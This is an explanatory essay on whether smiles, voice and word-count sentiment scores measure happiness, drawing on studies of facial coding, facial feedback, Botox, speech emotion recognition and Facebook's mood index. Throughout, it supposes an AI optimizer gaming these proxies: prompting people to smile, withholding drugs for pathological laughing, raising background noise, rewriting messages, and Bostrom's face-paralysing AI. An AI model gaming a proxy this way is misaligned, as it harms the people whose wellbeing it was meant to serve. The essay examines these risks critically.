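Coding the largest collections of images by hand would take decades, so developers have automated the work. The software finds the face in each frame and locates landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. A model trained on images coded by experts then estimates which action units are present and how strong they are. Open-source toolkits such as *OpenAHBU* (2026) let anyone analyze facial behavior this way.

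Barrett and colleagues report that software matched expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front. Accuracy dropped below 83 percent on pictures from everyday life in a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms. Newer software is probably better, but even with perfect coding, Ana's employer would learn only how her face moved.

A second step converts the movements into a score. To see how, number the grades A to E from 1 to 5, use 0 for a movement that is absent, and take this invented formula:

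z = L + 0.5C − 3

happiness score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z))

L is the strength of the lip corner puller, and C is the strength of the cheek raiser. If Ana smiles moderately with only her mouth (L = 3, C = 0), she scores 50. If she grins with raised cheeks (L = 4, C = 4), she scores 95. If she reads a message saying that her mother is well enough to leave the hospital, but her face stays still, she scores 5.

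Developers introduce the inference from movement to feeling when they choose the numbers in such a formula, typically so that the scores match labels people have given to a set of pictures. A labeler looks at a stranger's face and picks a word such as "happy", usually without knowing how the stranger felt, and many of the pictures show people posing. The score therefore estimates how likely labelers are to call a face happy. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which describes an art installation about such software, calls the output a physical measurement "renamed as an emotion".

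Many newer systems skip the action units and learn the labels directly from the pixels, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that AI models that handle both images and text can exceed the level of agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion, but those experts were also judging faces by their appearance. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83 percent happy in 2005. A painting has no feelings, so the software can only have been rating her expression.

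### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Ekman was the best-known defender of inferring feelings from facial expressions. On his basic-emotion view, happiness, anger, fear and a few other emotions evolved with typical facial expressions that people share everywhere, and the typical expression of happiness is the Duchenne smile. But social "display rules" lead people to hide some expressions and fake others. A runner-up may smile at the winner, for example, but on this view the smile conceals the expression that would otherwise have appeared.

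Some of Ekman's evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. Ekman read them short stories and asked them to make the face they would make if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose the emotion from a list of six. The students were right 73 percent of the time for happiness, the highest rate for any of the six, but only 18 percent for fear. However, the experiment tested what people think a happy face looks like rather than what their faces do when they are happy.

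Ekman's successors hold a less strict version of his theory. *Semantic Space Theory* describes feelings as blends of more than 20 kinds of emotion, with no sharp boundaries between the kinds. Leading researchers in this tradition also accept that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with a feeling.

Barrett and colleagues agree that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they argue that expressions are neither reliable nor specific enough to justify inferring how someone feels. A smile would be a reliable sign if happy people nearly always smiled, and a specific one if people rarely smiled for other reasons. They also doubt that expressions vary only because display rules interfere. On their view, happy people may smile, cry or sit still, depending on what suits the situation.

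Poor specificity is the more serious problem for a happiness optimizer. The optimizer misses a good moment if Ana is happy without smiling, but if she smiles for other reasons, it can earn reward by supplying those reasons. Researchers also know the least about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the expected face when they aren't feeling the emotion.

Barrett continues to argue that machine learning has not settled the century-old debate over how to classify emotions, and that something gets lost when people place feelings into tidy categories, Northeastern Global News reported on November 30, 2026. According to INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026), the new analysis shows that the answer to that question is far more complicated than many emotion-recognition products imply.

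Barrett's group made a related argument with brain scans in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025). An earlier study had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 categories of emotion. When the group reanalyzed the data with fewer assumptions about the categories, the matches did not reappear, and the patterns varied widely between people. The same worry applies to programs that read faces on camera. If developers give a program seven labels, it will assign one of them to every face, so its success can't show that feelings come in seven kinds.

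The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, points out that any correlation between 0 and 1 refutes both the claim that faces have nothing to do with feelings and the claim that they always reveal them. For an optimizer, what matters is how strongly smiles correlate with feelings.

### How often happy people smile

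*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) gives the best-known estimate, combining studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion only about 13 percent of the time, or 23 percent when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. These figures are averages over all six emotions, and the match was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

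*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply by other psychologists, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is larger than 76 percent of the average effects reported in meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies of amusement.

Both sides have a point, because a correlation of 0.30 is high for a psychological theory but low for a measuring instrument. The earlier bell-curve model used the same value, and in it an AI that picked the best of 1,000 plans raised wellbeing by almost one standard deviation. If a smile camera achieved 0.30, it would be a far better marker than cortisol or a watch's stress score, provided the AI could only choose among ordinary days.

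A 2013 review of laboratory experiments by Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann found that smiling is closely linked to amusement, but that its link to other pleasant emotions is weak to moderate. Mauss and colleagues found in 2005 that people's smiles followed their amusement from moment to moment during a film, with a within-person correlation of about 0.7, among the highest for any marker of mood. A camera may therefore detect very accurately whether someone finds a comedy funny. But an optimizer that relied on it would recommend comedies over novels, gardening and long walks, which people often enjoy without smiling.

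Smiling also depends heavily on who is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of the 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

The psychologist Alan Fridlund demonstrated the effect in a laboratory in 1991. People watched a pleasant film alone, alone but believing that a friend was watching it in another room, or together with the friend. They smiled more when they had real or imagined company, but reported feeling no happier. An AI could therefore raise Ana's score by moving her from a quiet office she likes to a busy corridor where she has to greet forty people a day.

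### Smiling as part of the job

People also smile when they feel bad. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 14 of the 40 men laughed nervously or smiled as they gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. People smile out of embarrassment, to appease an angry boss, or to end a conversation politely.

Many employers require workers to smile. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who studied flight attendants, introduced the term "emotional labor" in *The Managed Heart* (1983). It means managing one's feelings and expressions as part of a paid job. Workers can do this by surface acting, putting on an expression without changing the feeling, or by deep acting, trying to feel what the job requires. A flight attendant who forces a smile at a drunk passenger is surface acting. If she reminds herself that he may be terrified of flying and begins to feel sorry for him,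 she is deep acting.

In a 2011 meta-analysis of 95 studies of emotional labor, Hülsheger and Schewe found that surface acting had a correlation of about 0.44 with emotional exhaustion after correction for measurement error. Deep acting was only weakly related to exhaustion and went with more satisfied customers. The correlation for surface acting is higher than the 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between emotions and expressions, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first concerns people's habits at work and the second mostly concerns brief episodes in a laboratory. Still, if most of Ana's smiles at the reception desk are surface acting, it's quite possible that more smiling there goes with a worse mood.

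Surveys of this kind can't show that faking smiles wears people out, because exhausted workers may have less real cheerfulness to offer and so fake more. Two studies that followed people over time make that less likely to be the whole explanation. In a study of trainee teachers, those who did more surface acting were under more strain later. Scott and Barnes (2011) followed bus drivers for two weeks and found that their moods worsened on days when they did more surface acting. Difficult passengers could have caused both the acting and the bad mood, but a system that demanded smiles would presumably demand them on those days too.

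Some workplaces have automated the demand that employees smile. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors at its Beijing office to open when someone smiled. An employee in a terrible mood would have had to smile to get to their desk, so counting smiles at the door would have overstated how happy the staff were.

### Smiles from electrodes and disease

A person can smile without intending to. Duchenne produced smiles by applying electric current to people's faces. His main subject was an old man with little feeling in his face, so the current hardly hurt him. In the photographs, published in 1862, the man can appear delighted, although he had no particular reason to be.

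Doctors have also produced smiles by stimulating the brain. In 2006, Sperli and colleagues described a patient with epilepsy whose doctors used implanted electrodes to stimulate part of the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain. The patient smiled on one side of the face and began laughing when the doctors increased the current, but felt no amusement.

After a stroke or with multiple sclerosis or motor neuron disease, some people have sudden fits of laughing or crying that don't match how they feel. Neurologists call this pathological laughing and crying, or pseudobulbar affect. A man may laugh uncontrollably at a funeral and be mortified. In a trial of 326 patients, those given a combination of dextromethorphan and quinidine had a little over half as many episodes a day as those on placebo. An AI rewarded for smiles and laughter would have reason to keep these drugs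 from any patient whose fits were mostly laughter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an extreme case, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent smiles. If its programmer forbids it to interfere directly with facial muscles, the AI instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The case of the patient with epilepsy shows that this is physically possible, at least for a few seconds in one person.

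Tetanus is even closer to Bostrom's example. The bacterium's toxin makes muscles contract and stay contracted. In the face, this pulls the mouth into a fixed grin called risus sardonicus. The patient is conscious and often in agony, but a system that measured happiness by counting smiles would give them a nearly perfect score for as long as the grin lasted.

People can also be happy without smiling, so a smile is neither sufficient nor necessary for happiness. People with Moebius syndrome are born with weak or paralyzed facial muscles, and many of them can't smile, but they still enjoy jokes, fall in love and look forward to holidays.

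Bostrom's example requires an AI with enormous power over people's bodies, which an office camera lacks. But a much weaker system rewarded for smiles has the same incentive to show Ana an on-screen reminder to smile.

### Whether smiling makes people happier

The one good argument for the reminder is the facial feedback hypothesis, which is that expressions influence feelings as well as the other way around, so smiling makes people somewhat happier. If the effect were large, making people smile would be a reasonable way to help them.

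In the most famous test, from 1988, people held a pen either in their teeth, which forces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen in their teeth found cartoons funnier. *Kinds of Replication* recounts that when 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 participants, the average difference was close to zero.

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis then designed a larger experiment together as the Many Smiles Collaboration. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March et al., 2022) reports data from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants posed happy and neutral expressions and rated how happy they felt on a seven-point scale. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held a pen in their mouths. Half of the participants also looked at pleasant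 pictures while they posed.

| How people produced the smile | Extra happiness compared with a neutral pose |
|---|---|
| Copying a photograph | 0.49 points |
| Moving particular muscles | 0.40 points |
| Pen in the teeth | 0.04 points |

The average effect was 0.31 points, about 5 percent of the scale. Looking at the pleasant pictures had nearly the same effect, 0.30 points. Posing also worked without any pictures, so a smile can start a pleasant feeling as well as strengthen an existing one.

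Coles and colleagues based their main results on the 1,504 participants who showed no awareness of the hypothesis, leaving out 46 percent of the sample. People who guessed the experiment's purpose might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Boredom with the neutral pose seems to account for part of the effect among people who moved particular muscles. Compared with an unrelated filler task, moving those muscles added only 0.20 points, while copying the photograph still added 0.48. The effect was also larger in people who felt their smile resembled a genuine one.

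So the reminder on Ana's screen might make her slightly happier for a moment, a tiny gain compared with the change in her score, which could go from 5 to 95. Coles told Medical News Today that a posed smile has a very small effect, and there isn't yet enough research to know whether such effects add up over time. The participants also smiled only briefly, and nobody was being rude to them. When people smile at angry customers for hours, research on surface acting suggests that the strain outweighs any benefit from using the muscles.

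### Botulinum toxin for depression

Cosmetic medicine offers another test of facial feedback. Doctors inject botulinum toxin (Botox) between the eyebrows to smooth frown lines, and it weakens the muscles there for about three months. If frowning contributes to sadness, preventing frowns should relieve depression. Many happiness scores also go down when a person's eyebrows are lowered, so the injection would raise such a score whether or not it helped the person.

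The first trials found large benefits. Wollmer and colleagues (2012) gave 30 patients with persistent depression a single treatment with either the toxin or a salt water placebo. Six weeks later, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 47 percent in the toxin group and 9 percent in the placebo group, a difference of 1.28 standard deviations. Among the 74 patients Finzi and Rosenthal (2014) analyzed, depression fell by at least half in 52 percent of those given the toxin and 15 percent of those given placebo. A 2019 meta-analysis by Coles and others put the average difference at 0.83 standard deviations. For antidepressant drugs, the difference is typically about 0.3.

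The same meta-analysis gave reasons to think that 0.83 is too high, the most obvious being poor blinding. A patient who can no longer frown can tell that the injection wasn't salt water, and so can anyone who looks at her forehead. Most patients in these trials who received the toxin guessed correctly. Hope alone can substantially improve depression, and disappointment may have made the placebo groups worse.

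Results also became weaker as trials grew. Brin and colleagues (2020) tested two doses of botulinum toxin in 255 women with depression. After six weeks, the lower dose had reduced depression scores by 3.7 points more than placebo on a 60-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The higher dose was not clearly better than placebo. If the toxin worked by preventing frowns, it would be odd for a higher dose to do less.

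Botulinum toxin may relieve depression for reasons unrelated to facial feedback. People who look less angry may get friendlier reactions from others, and some patients are pleased with their appearance. In 2020, Makunts, Wollmer and Abagyan examined side-effect reports that doctors and patients had sent to the US government. Patients who had received the toxin reported depression less often than patients who had received other treatments for the same conditions, even when the injections were in the neck, limbs or bladder. Such reports are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that the effect depends on the frown.

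The treatment may help some patients a good deal, but an optimizer that scored faces couldn't identify them, because every patient's frown would disappear within days, even if they remained just as depressed.

### Counting only Duchenne smiles

Designers could perhaps avoid most of these problems by counting a smile only if the cheeks also rise. If Duchenne was right that people can't fake the movement around the eyes, smiles prompted by photographers, bosses or on-screen reminders would not count.

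Some evidence supports this proposal. For *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman and colleagues recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not. *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* argues that these smiles evolved to show others that someone is generally happy, and that the signal works because unhappy people find the smiles difficult to produce.

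But people can produce Duchenne smiles on request. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* cites several studies in which they did, including one where about 60 percent of adults succeeded. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which 96 students role-played either real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, or fake pleasure, such as receiving a gift they didn't like. Coders classified 31 percent of the smiles as Duchenne smiles when students acted out real pleasure and 24 percent when they acted out fake pleasure.

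If those rates held for Ana, and half of her smiles were genuine, counting only Duchenne smiles would raise the genuine share of counted smiles from 50 to about 56 percent, but it would exclude 69 percent of her genuine smiles. The students were acting in both situations, so the experiment is weak evidence about spontaneous smiles. But it shows what happens when people have a reason to look happy, which is the situation an optimizer would create.

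Research on spontaneous smiles is only a little more encouraging. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, Girard, Morency and colleagues recorded 136 volunteers during tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or physical pain, and asked them after each task how they had felt. Raised cheeks gave some information about positive emotion, but most of it was already available from other features of the smile, and it depended heavily on the task. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a reply to the honest-signal argument, concludes that no single study shows that Duchenne smiles indicate only felt positive emotion.

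Raised cheeks may reflect the intensity of a feeling, whether good or bad. In *Darwin's Duchenne*, Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013) filmed six-month-old babies while a parent played with them and then while the parent kept a blank, unresponsive face. The babies raised their cheeks and narrowed their eyes during both their strongest smiles and their strongest cries. Adults in pain tighten the same muscle. If so, cheek raising would resemble heart rate, which also rises with both joy and distress, and an observer would have to tell the two apart by the mouth, the part of a smile that people find easiest to fake.

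Under the new rule, an AI that had been telling Ana to smile would only have to tell her to smile with her eyes. A bigger smile would often satisfy the rule, because pulling the lip corners strongly also pushes up the cheeks.

The rule would also give wrong results for people whose eye muscles don't move normally. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* used photographs of patients before and after botulinum toxin treatment for crow's feet, which weakens the outer part of the muscle around the eye. Observers rated the smiles from before treatment as happier, although the patients were posing in both sets. A Duchenne detector would probably make the same mistake and score a woman as less happy after treatment, even if she was thrilled with the result. An AI that relied on the detector would then advise other people against the treatment.

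## Voice and text sentiment

A smile alone is ambiguous, but people often put their feelings into words. Call centers, messaging apps and social networks already handle enormous amounts of speech and writing, and software can turn any of it into a sentiment score, a number for how positive it sounds or reads. An AI that maximized this score could try to change how a person's voice sounds, which words they choose, or which of their words reach the software.

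### What software measures in a voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the throat vibrate. Software usually measures four properties of the resulting sound:

- Pitch: how fast the folds vibrate, typically 100 to 120 times a second in men and about 200 in women.
- Loudness: how strong the sound is, which depends largely on how hard the speaker pushes air through the folds.
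- Speech rate: how many words or syllables the speaker gets through in a minute.
- Voice quality: how clear, rough or breathy the voice sounds. One measure compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it. Another, jitter, is the variation in length from one vibration to the next, rather like HRV for the vocal folds.

Prosody, the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech, tends to reveal arousal better than valence. An aroused person breathes harder and tenses the throat muscles, so someone who has just won a raffle and someone whose flight has just been canceled may both speak loudly, fast and at a high pitch. Contented and sad people may both speak softly. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of research and concludes that it's still unclear how acoustic features map onto emotional states.

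Software has the same difficulty. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a model small enough to run on a phone. Its developers trained it on one collection of emotional speech and tested it on another, in which actors performed each emotion. It identified the emotion correctly 46.64 percent of the time, and its answers clustered by how aroused the actors sounded rather than by which emotion they performed.

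### Acted emotion and everyday speech

Actors are convenient for this research because the experimenter knows which emotion they are supposed to express. But their recordings show how people convey an emotion, which they can do without feeling it. In *Beyond semantics*, speakers recited classical Chinese poetry at a higher pitch and faster pace to express joy, and at a lower pitch and slower pace to express sorrow. Japanese listeners who understood little or none of the text could still judge its mood from the sound.

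Recordings of spontaneous speech don't rely on acting, but someone still has to label the emotion in them. At least five online workers labeled each clip in MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025). The test set leaves out clips on which they couldn't agree. A model trained on these labels learns how a podcaster sounds to strangers, much as a smile detector learns how a face looks to them. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* used clips from German radio interviews with people in emotional situations, chosen so that the words didn't reveal the emotion (for example, "up to the crossbar"). Here too, the researchers inferred the emotion from the situation and the rest of the interview.

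The better test is to ask the speakers how they feel. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,285 recordings from 934 American students. Three times a day, a phone app asked the students to rate how content, sad and energetic they felt, then to record a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The table gives the correlation between the software's predictions and the ratings, for students whose recordings were not used to train the software.

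| What the software used | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody and voice quality (88 measures) | 0.15 | no usable prediction | 0.11 |
| Counts of words in various categories | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| A language model's representation of the transcript | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| A neural network's representation of the audio | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Everything together | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

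The students' words were far more informative than their delivery. The neural network that used the audio did nearly as well as the transcripts, but probably because it had picked up some of the words. *Semantic content outperforms speech prosody in predicting affective experience in naturalistic settings*, which covers 25,403 phone recordings from two field studies, also found that prosody carried little information about felt mood. According to the paper, many commercial products infer feelings from prosody after training on acted or labeled speech. In *(Not) hearing happiness* (2019), three machine-learning methods barely beat chance at predicting changes in a person's happy mood from the sound of recordings.

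Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026) report results more favorable to voice as a sign of mood in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, which followed 289 students for over two months. The students kept a voice journal and picked emojis to show how they felt. On days when a student chose more negative emojis, their voice tended to be lower and quieter than usual. For each standard deviation that a student's pitch rose above its usual level, the odds of a more negative mood fell by about 20 percent. The odds fell by only about 8 percent for the same rise in positive wording.

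The prompts may explain why voice did better than words here. Li and colleagues asked students to describe, for example, a place they liked to visit, which gave them little reason to mention a bad mood, whereas Koch and colleagues asked directly about feelings. The negative emojis included "tired" and "sad", so a quiet voice may have reflected low energy as much as unhappiness. Several of the researchers work for the company that owns the app, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

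### Recognizing depression or recognizing the speaker

Depression should be easier to hear than a passing mood, and many recent papers report that software detects it from speech with more than 90 percent accuracy. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of this software had learned to recognize the people in its training data. They cut interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed, into 6,545 short clips. They then trained each model twice on the same number of clips, once with other clips of the test speakers included and once without, and tested both versions on the same 38 speakers.

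One model's accuracy was 97.65 percent on speakers included in its training data and 58.74 percent on new speakers. Even the lower figure overstates the model's ability, because another model in the study scored 54.76 percent, and its other results match those from giving every clip the same answer. The best model reached 70.31 percent on new speakers.

Each person had given only one interview, so their label never changed, and a model could get the right answer by recognizing the speaker. The 97.65 percent model was able to do this, since its internal representations identified the speaker correctly in about nine clips out of ten. This fault is particularly bad in a target because a model that has learned from Ana's January recordings that her voice belongs to a depressed person may keep giving her the same score after she recovers. An optimizer could then improve her life for months without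 improving her score, while a change of microphone might improve it immediately.

Other recent figures lie between these extremes. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports F1 scores of 82 to 85 percent. (F1 combines the share of depressed people a model identifies with the share of its positive results that are correct.) Speech on happy or sad topics helped more than speech on neutral ones, which suggested to the researchers that arousal mattered more than valence. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) tested models on patients who had another illness and spoke another language. Results of "not depressed" were correct 88 percent of the time, but results of "depressed" were less reliable.

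A screening tool this accurate might help a doctor decide whom to call. It would be less useful for a happiness optimizer, which has to detect whether the same person felt better from one day to the next.

### Changing a voice without improving mood

People automatically speak louder and at a higher pitch over background noise (the Lombard effect). In Li and colleagues' data, louder and higher voices were associated with better moods, so an AI trained on such data could raise someone's mood score by turning up the music in their kitchen.

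Drugs can change speech regardless of mood. Alcohol slows and slurs speech and raises many people's pitch, whether they are celebrating or drinking alone. Amphetamines make people talk more and faster, including people who are anxious and haven't slept. An AI that took fast, lively speech as a sign of happiness would count these people as happy and treat the drug's effect as an improvement.

Illness can make people sound unhappy when they aren't. A cold or laryngitis makes the voice lower and rougher for a week. Parkinson's disease often makes it permanently soft and monotonous, and strangers may think a patient is sad or bored. Speech therapy can teach him to speak louder, which is worth doing because people will understand him better, but his sentiment score would then improve as if he had become happier.

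In 2024, the Japanese company SoftBank announced software that makes angry callers sound calm to call-center workers by changing their tone but not their words. This may well spare the workers some misery, but if the company also judged customers' satisfaction from the altered audio, its angriest customers would seem content.

Changing how a voice sounds can sometimes affect the speaker's mood. In 2016, Aucouturier and colleagues had people read a story aloud while hearing themselves through headphones, as software gradually made their voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Most readers didn't notice the change, and those who heard a happier voice tended to report feeling happier. As with posed smiles, though, even a large change in the sound is likely to change the mood only a little.

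### Counting words

The simplest way to score a text is to count its emotional words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the program that psychologists have used most for this, contains lists of words for positive emotion, negative emotion and dozens of other categories. It reports the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. An easy way to get a single score is to subtract one percentage from the other:

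score = 100 × (positive words − negative words) / all words

Suppose Ana texts her sister, "I'd love one pretty good day." LIWC's positive list has included "love", "pretty" and "good", so three of her six words count as positive and none as negative. Her score of +50 is extremely high, since only a few percent of the words in ordinary writing are positive. Her sister would realize that Ana hasn't had a good day in a while.

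Words like "pretty" also distort the scores of negative sentences. The Psychologist gives the example "it was pretty terrible", where "pretty" would count as positive and cancel out "terrible", leaving a score of zero.

Language models handle such sentences much better because they consider the whole text. But a model can understand the text correctly and still misjudge how the writer feels. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) tested a language model on comments from baseball fans who had also rated their day at the ballpark from 0 to 10. One fan gave it a 10, but the model predicted a 5 from her comment. A fan who loved the game might use the comment box to complain about the parking, because the ballpark can fix that. The errors largely canceled out over many fans, and the predictions followed the daily trend with a correlation of 0.92. That would be accurate enough for a stadium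 manager, but an AI that looks after one person can't average out its errors over many people.

The sentiment people express can differ from their mood for ordinary reasons. People exaggerate their anger to get a refund, and they tell their parents that everything is fine when it isn't. Someone writing a kind letter to a grieving friend may use "sorry", "loss" and "miss" in every paragraph and feel at peace afterwards.

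### Testing words against felt mood

*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether LIWC follows mood in everyday conversation. For a week, students carried a device that recorded snippets of their day, and they reported their emotions four times a day. Among the 185 students with enough data, LIWC's emotion scores had no significant relation to how they said they felt, either within a person or between people.

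The recordings did contain information about mood. When human observers listened to them and rated the students' emotions, their ratings had a standardized association of 0.37 with the students' own changes in positive emotion and 0.16 with their changes in negative emotion. Even the number of words a student spoke tracked positive emotion better than LIWC's emotion lists did, at 0.20. But as in the earlier example of the party, getting Ana to talk more might not improve her mood. Students also seemed to feel better when they talked about food, friends and plans, and worse when they talked about mathematics, though most of these findings could be due to chance.

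Sun and colleagues describe a similar result from Kross and colleagues, who collected Facebook posts and mood reports from 311 people. LIWC scores didn't predict how people felt around the time they posted, but human judges' ratings of the posts did.

Language models may also be able to infer mood from text, as human readers can. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7,680 short texts that 97 adolescents wrote on their phones alongside ratings of their mood. A model trained on the whole group explained 11 to 38 percent of the variation in negative emotions. When the researchers checked each adolescent separately, it explained an average of 6 to 11 percent. For general negative mood, the share ranged from zero for some adolescents to 41 percent for others.

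Scores from a GPT model worked better than word counts, but on average they too explained only about 10 percent of the changes in an individual adolescent's general negative mood. That is a correlation of roughly 0.3, about the same as for facial expressions. The topics linked to worse mood also differed between adolescents. One felt worse when writing about family, another when writing about work, and a third when dwelling on the past. An optimizer that relied only on the average pattern might steer the first adolescent away from the wrong subject.

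LIWC performed surprisingly well in Koch and colleagues' recordings, with a correlation of 0.33 for contentment, after detecting nothing in Sun and colleagues' data. This is partly because Koch and colleagues tested their models on new people, so the correlations reflected differences between cheerful and gloomy students as well as between good and bad moments. They also used all of LIWC's categories, not just the emotional ones. Most important, the app had just asked the students to talk about their feelings. Explicit emotion words explained only part of the result, since masking words like "happy" and "angry" lowered the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.07. But asking people to describe their feelings is very close to giving them a questionnaire, and the main advantage of a marker is that it doesn't require asking. Text seems to work best when that advantage is lost.

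An open question may even be better than a rating scale. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* found that people's own words reflected the effects of different urban environments on their mood more accurately than a standard questionnaire did. This is a good reason for an app to let Ana describe her day instead of giving it a number, but not a good reason to reward the app for what she writes. Koch and colleagues found that people who used more words such as "hope" and "wish", or who talked more about themselves, tended to be less content. An AI could exploit both patterns by changing "I wish I could see my friends" to "Friends are great".

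### Facebook's happiness index and the mood of counties

Some of the most ambitious uses of word counts concern whole populations. Kramer (2010), in *An Unobtrusive Behavioral Model of 'Gross National Happiness'*, described an index that Facebook built from the posts of about 100 million users. For each day, the index compared the percentages of positive and negative words with their usual levels:

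index = (P − average P) / (standard deviation of P) − (N − average N) / (standard deviation of N)

P is the day's percentage of positive words and N its percentage of negative words. If positive words were one standard deviation above average and negative words half a standard deviation below, the index would be 1.5.

Kramer offered two kinds of evidence that the index measured happiness. Users who wrote more positive words and fewer negative ones reported being more satisfied with their lives, and the index peaked on holidays. The first result is only a between-person association. The second may be partly an effect of greetings, since millions of people write "Happy Thanksgiving" on the same day, including some who are unhappy.

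In *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012) compared the index with a life-satisfaction questionnaire that an average of 34 Facebook users filled in each day for a year. The correlation was negative but not significant, so satisfaction was, if anything, higher when posts contained more negative words. They concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing.

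That conclusion is a little too strong, because life satisfaction changes slowly and day-to-day changes in an average of 34 people's answers are mostly noise. Wang and colleagues also compared averages over weeks, months and longer, which reduces the noise but leaves few data points. Still, Facebook's index needed supporting evidence, and this was a fair attempt to find it. *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?*, a separate study of individual users by Liu, Tov and colleagues, found that positive expressions didn't correlate with life satisfaction either. A later index based on tweets, described in *A year of pandemic*, ranked countries much as surveys did but had mixed success in tracking changes over time.

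The choice of scoring method can change whether a place looks happy or unhappy. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys in 1,208 US counties. Residents tended to report lower life satisfaction in counties whose tweets contained more positive words from the LIWC word list (a correlation of −0.21). Another popular word list had a correlation of −0.27. Models trained directly on the survey results had positive correlations of 0.51 to 0.64.

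The words "lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. When Jaidka and colleagues removed LIWC's three most misleading words, its correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to +0.13. Some negative words, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better educated users often write them.

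The models trained on survey answers are clearly better at measuring wellbeing in counties, but they would not be safer as targets. They seem to get much of their signal from income and education, since most of the associations shrank when the researchers took these into account. A system rewarded for such a model's estimate could raise it by getting people to write like prosperous professionals. Ana's score would rise if she replaced "lol" with remarks about a frustrating meeting. The methods were also much less accurate for individuals than for counties. Among 2,321 Facebook users, LIWC's positive words correlated with wellbeing at only 0.04, and the trained models' correlations stayed below 0.25.

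### The Facebook feed experiment

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could change the emotional tone of people's posts by changing what they saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 users over one week. Facebook left some of their friends' positive posts out of one group's News Feed and some of their friends' negative posts out of another's. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching LIWC list.

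The table shows how the users' own posts changed compared with those of the control groups. The effect size d is the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Posts that Facebook left out | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The largest of these effects was one fewer positive word per thousand. People also wrote about 3 percent fewer words when Facebook left out positive posts.

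Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread from one user to another. Emotions may have spread, but the experiment measured only words, using the tool that failed to track people's moods in the studies by Sun and Kross. Users may instead have adapted to the tone around them. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may feel it's the wrong time to post holiday photographs, even if she is enjoying the holiday. The researchers argued that mere imitation wouldn't explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative ones. But tact would explain it, because people in a cheerful conversation tend to share their good news and keep the bad to themselves.

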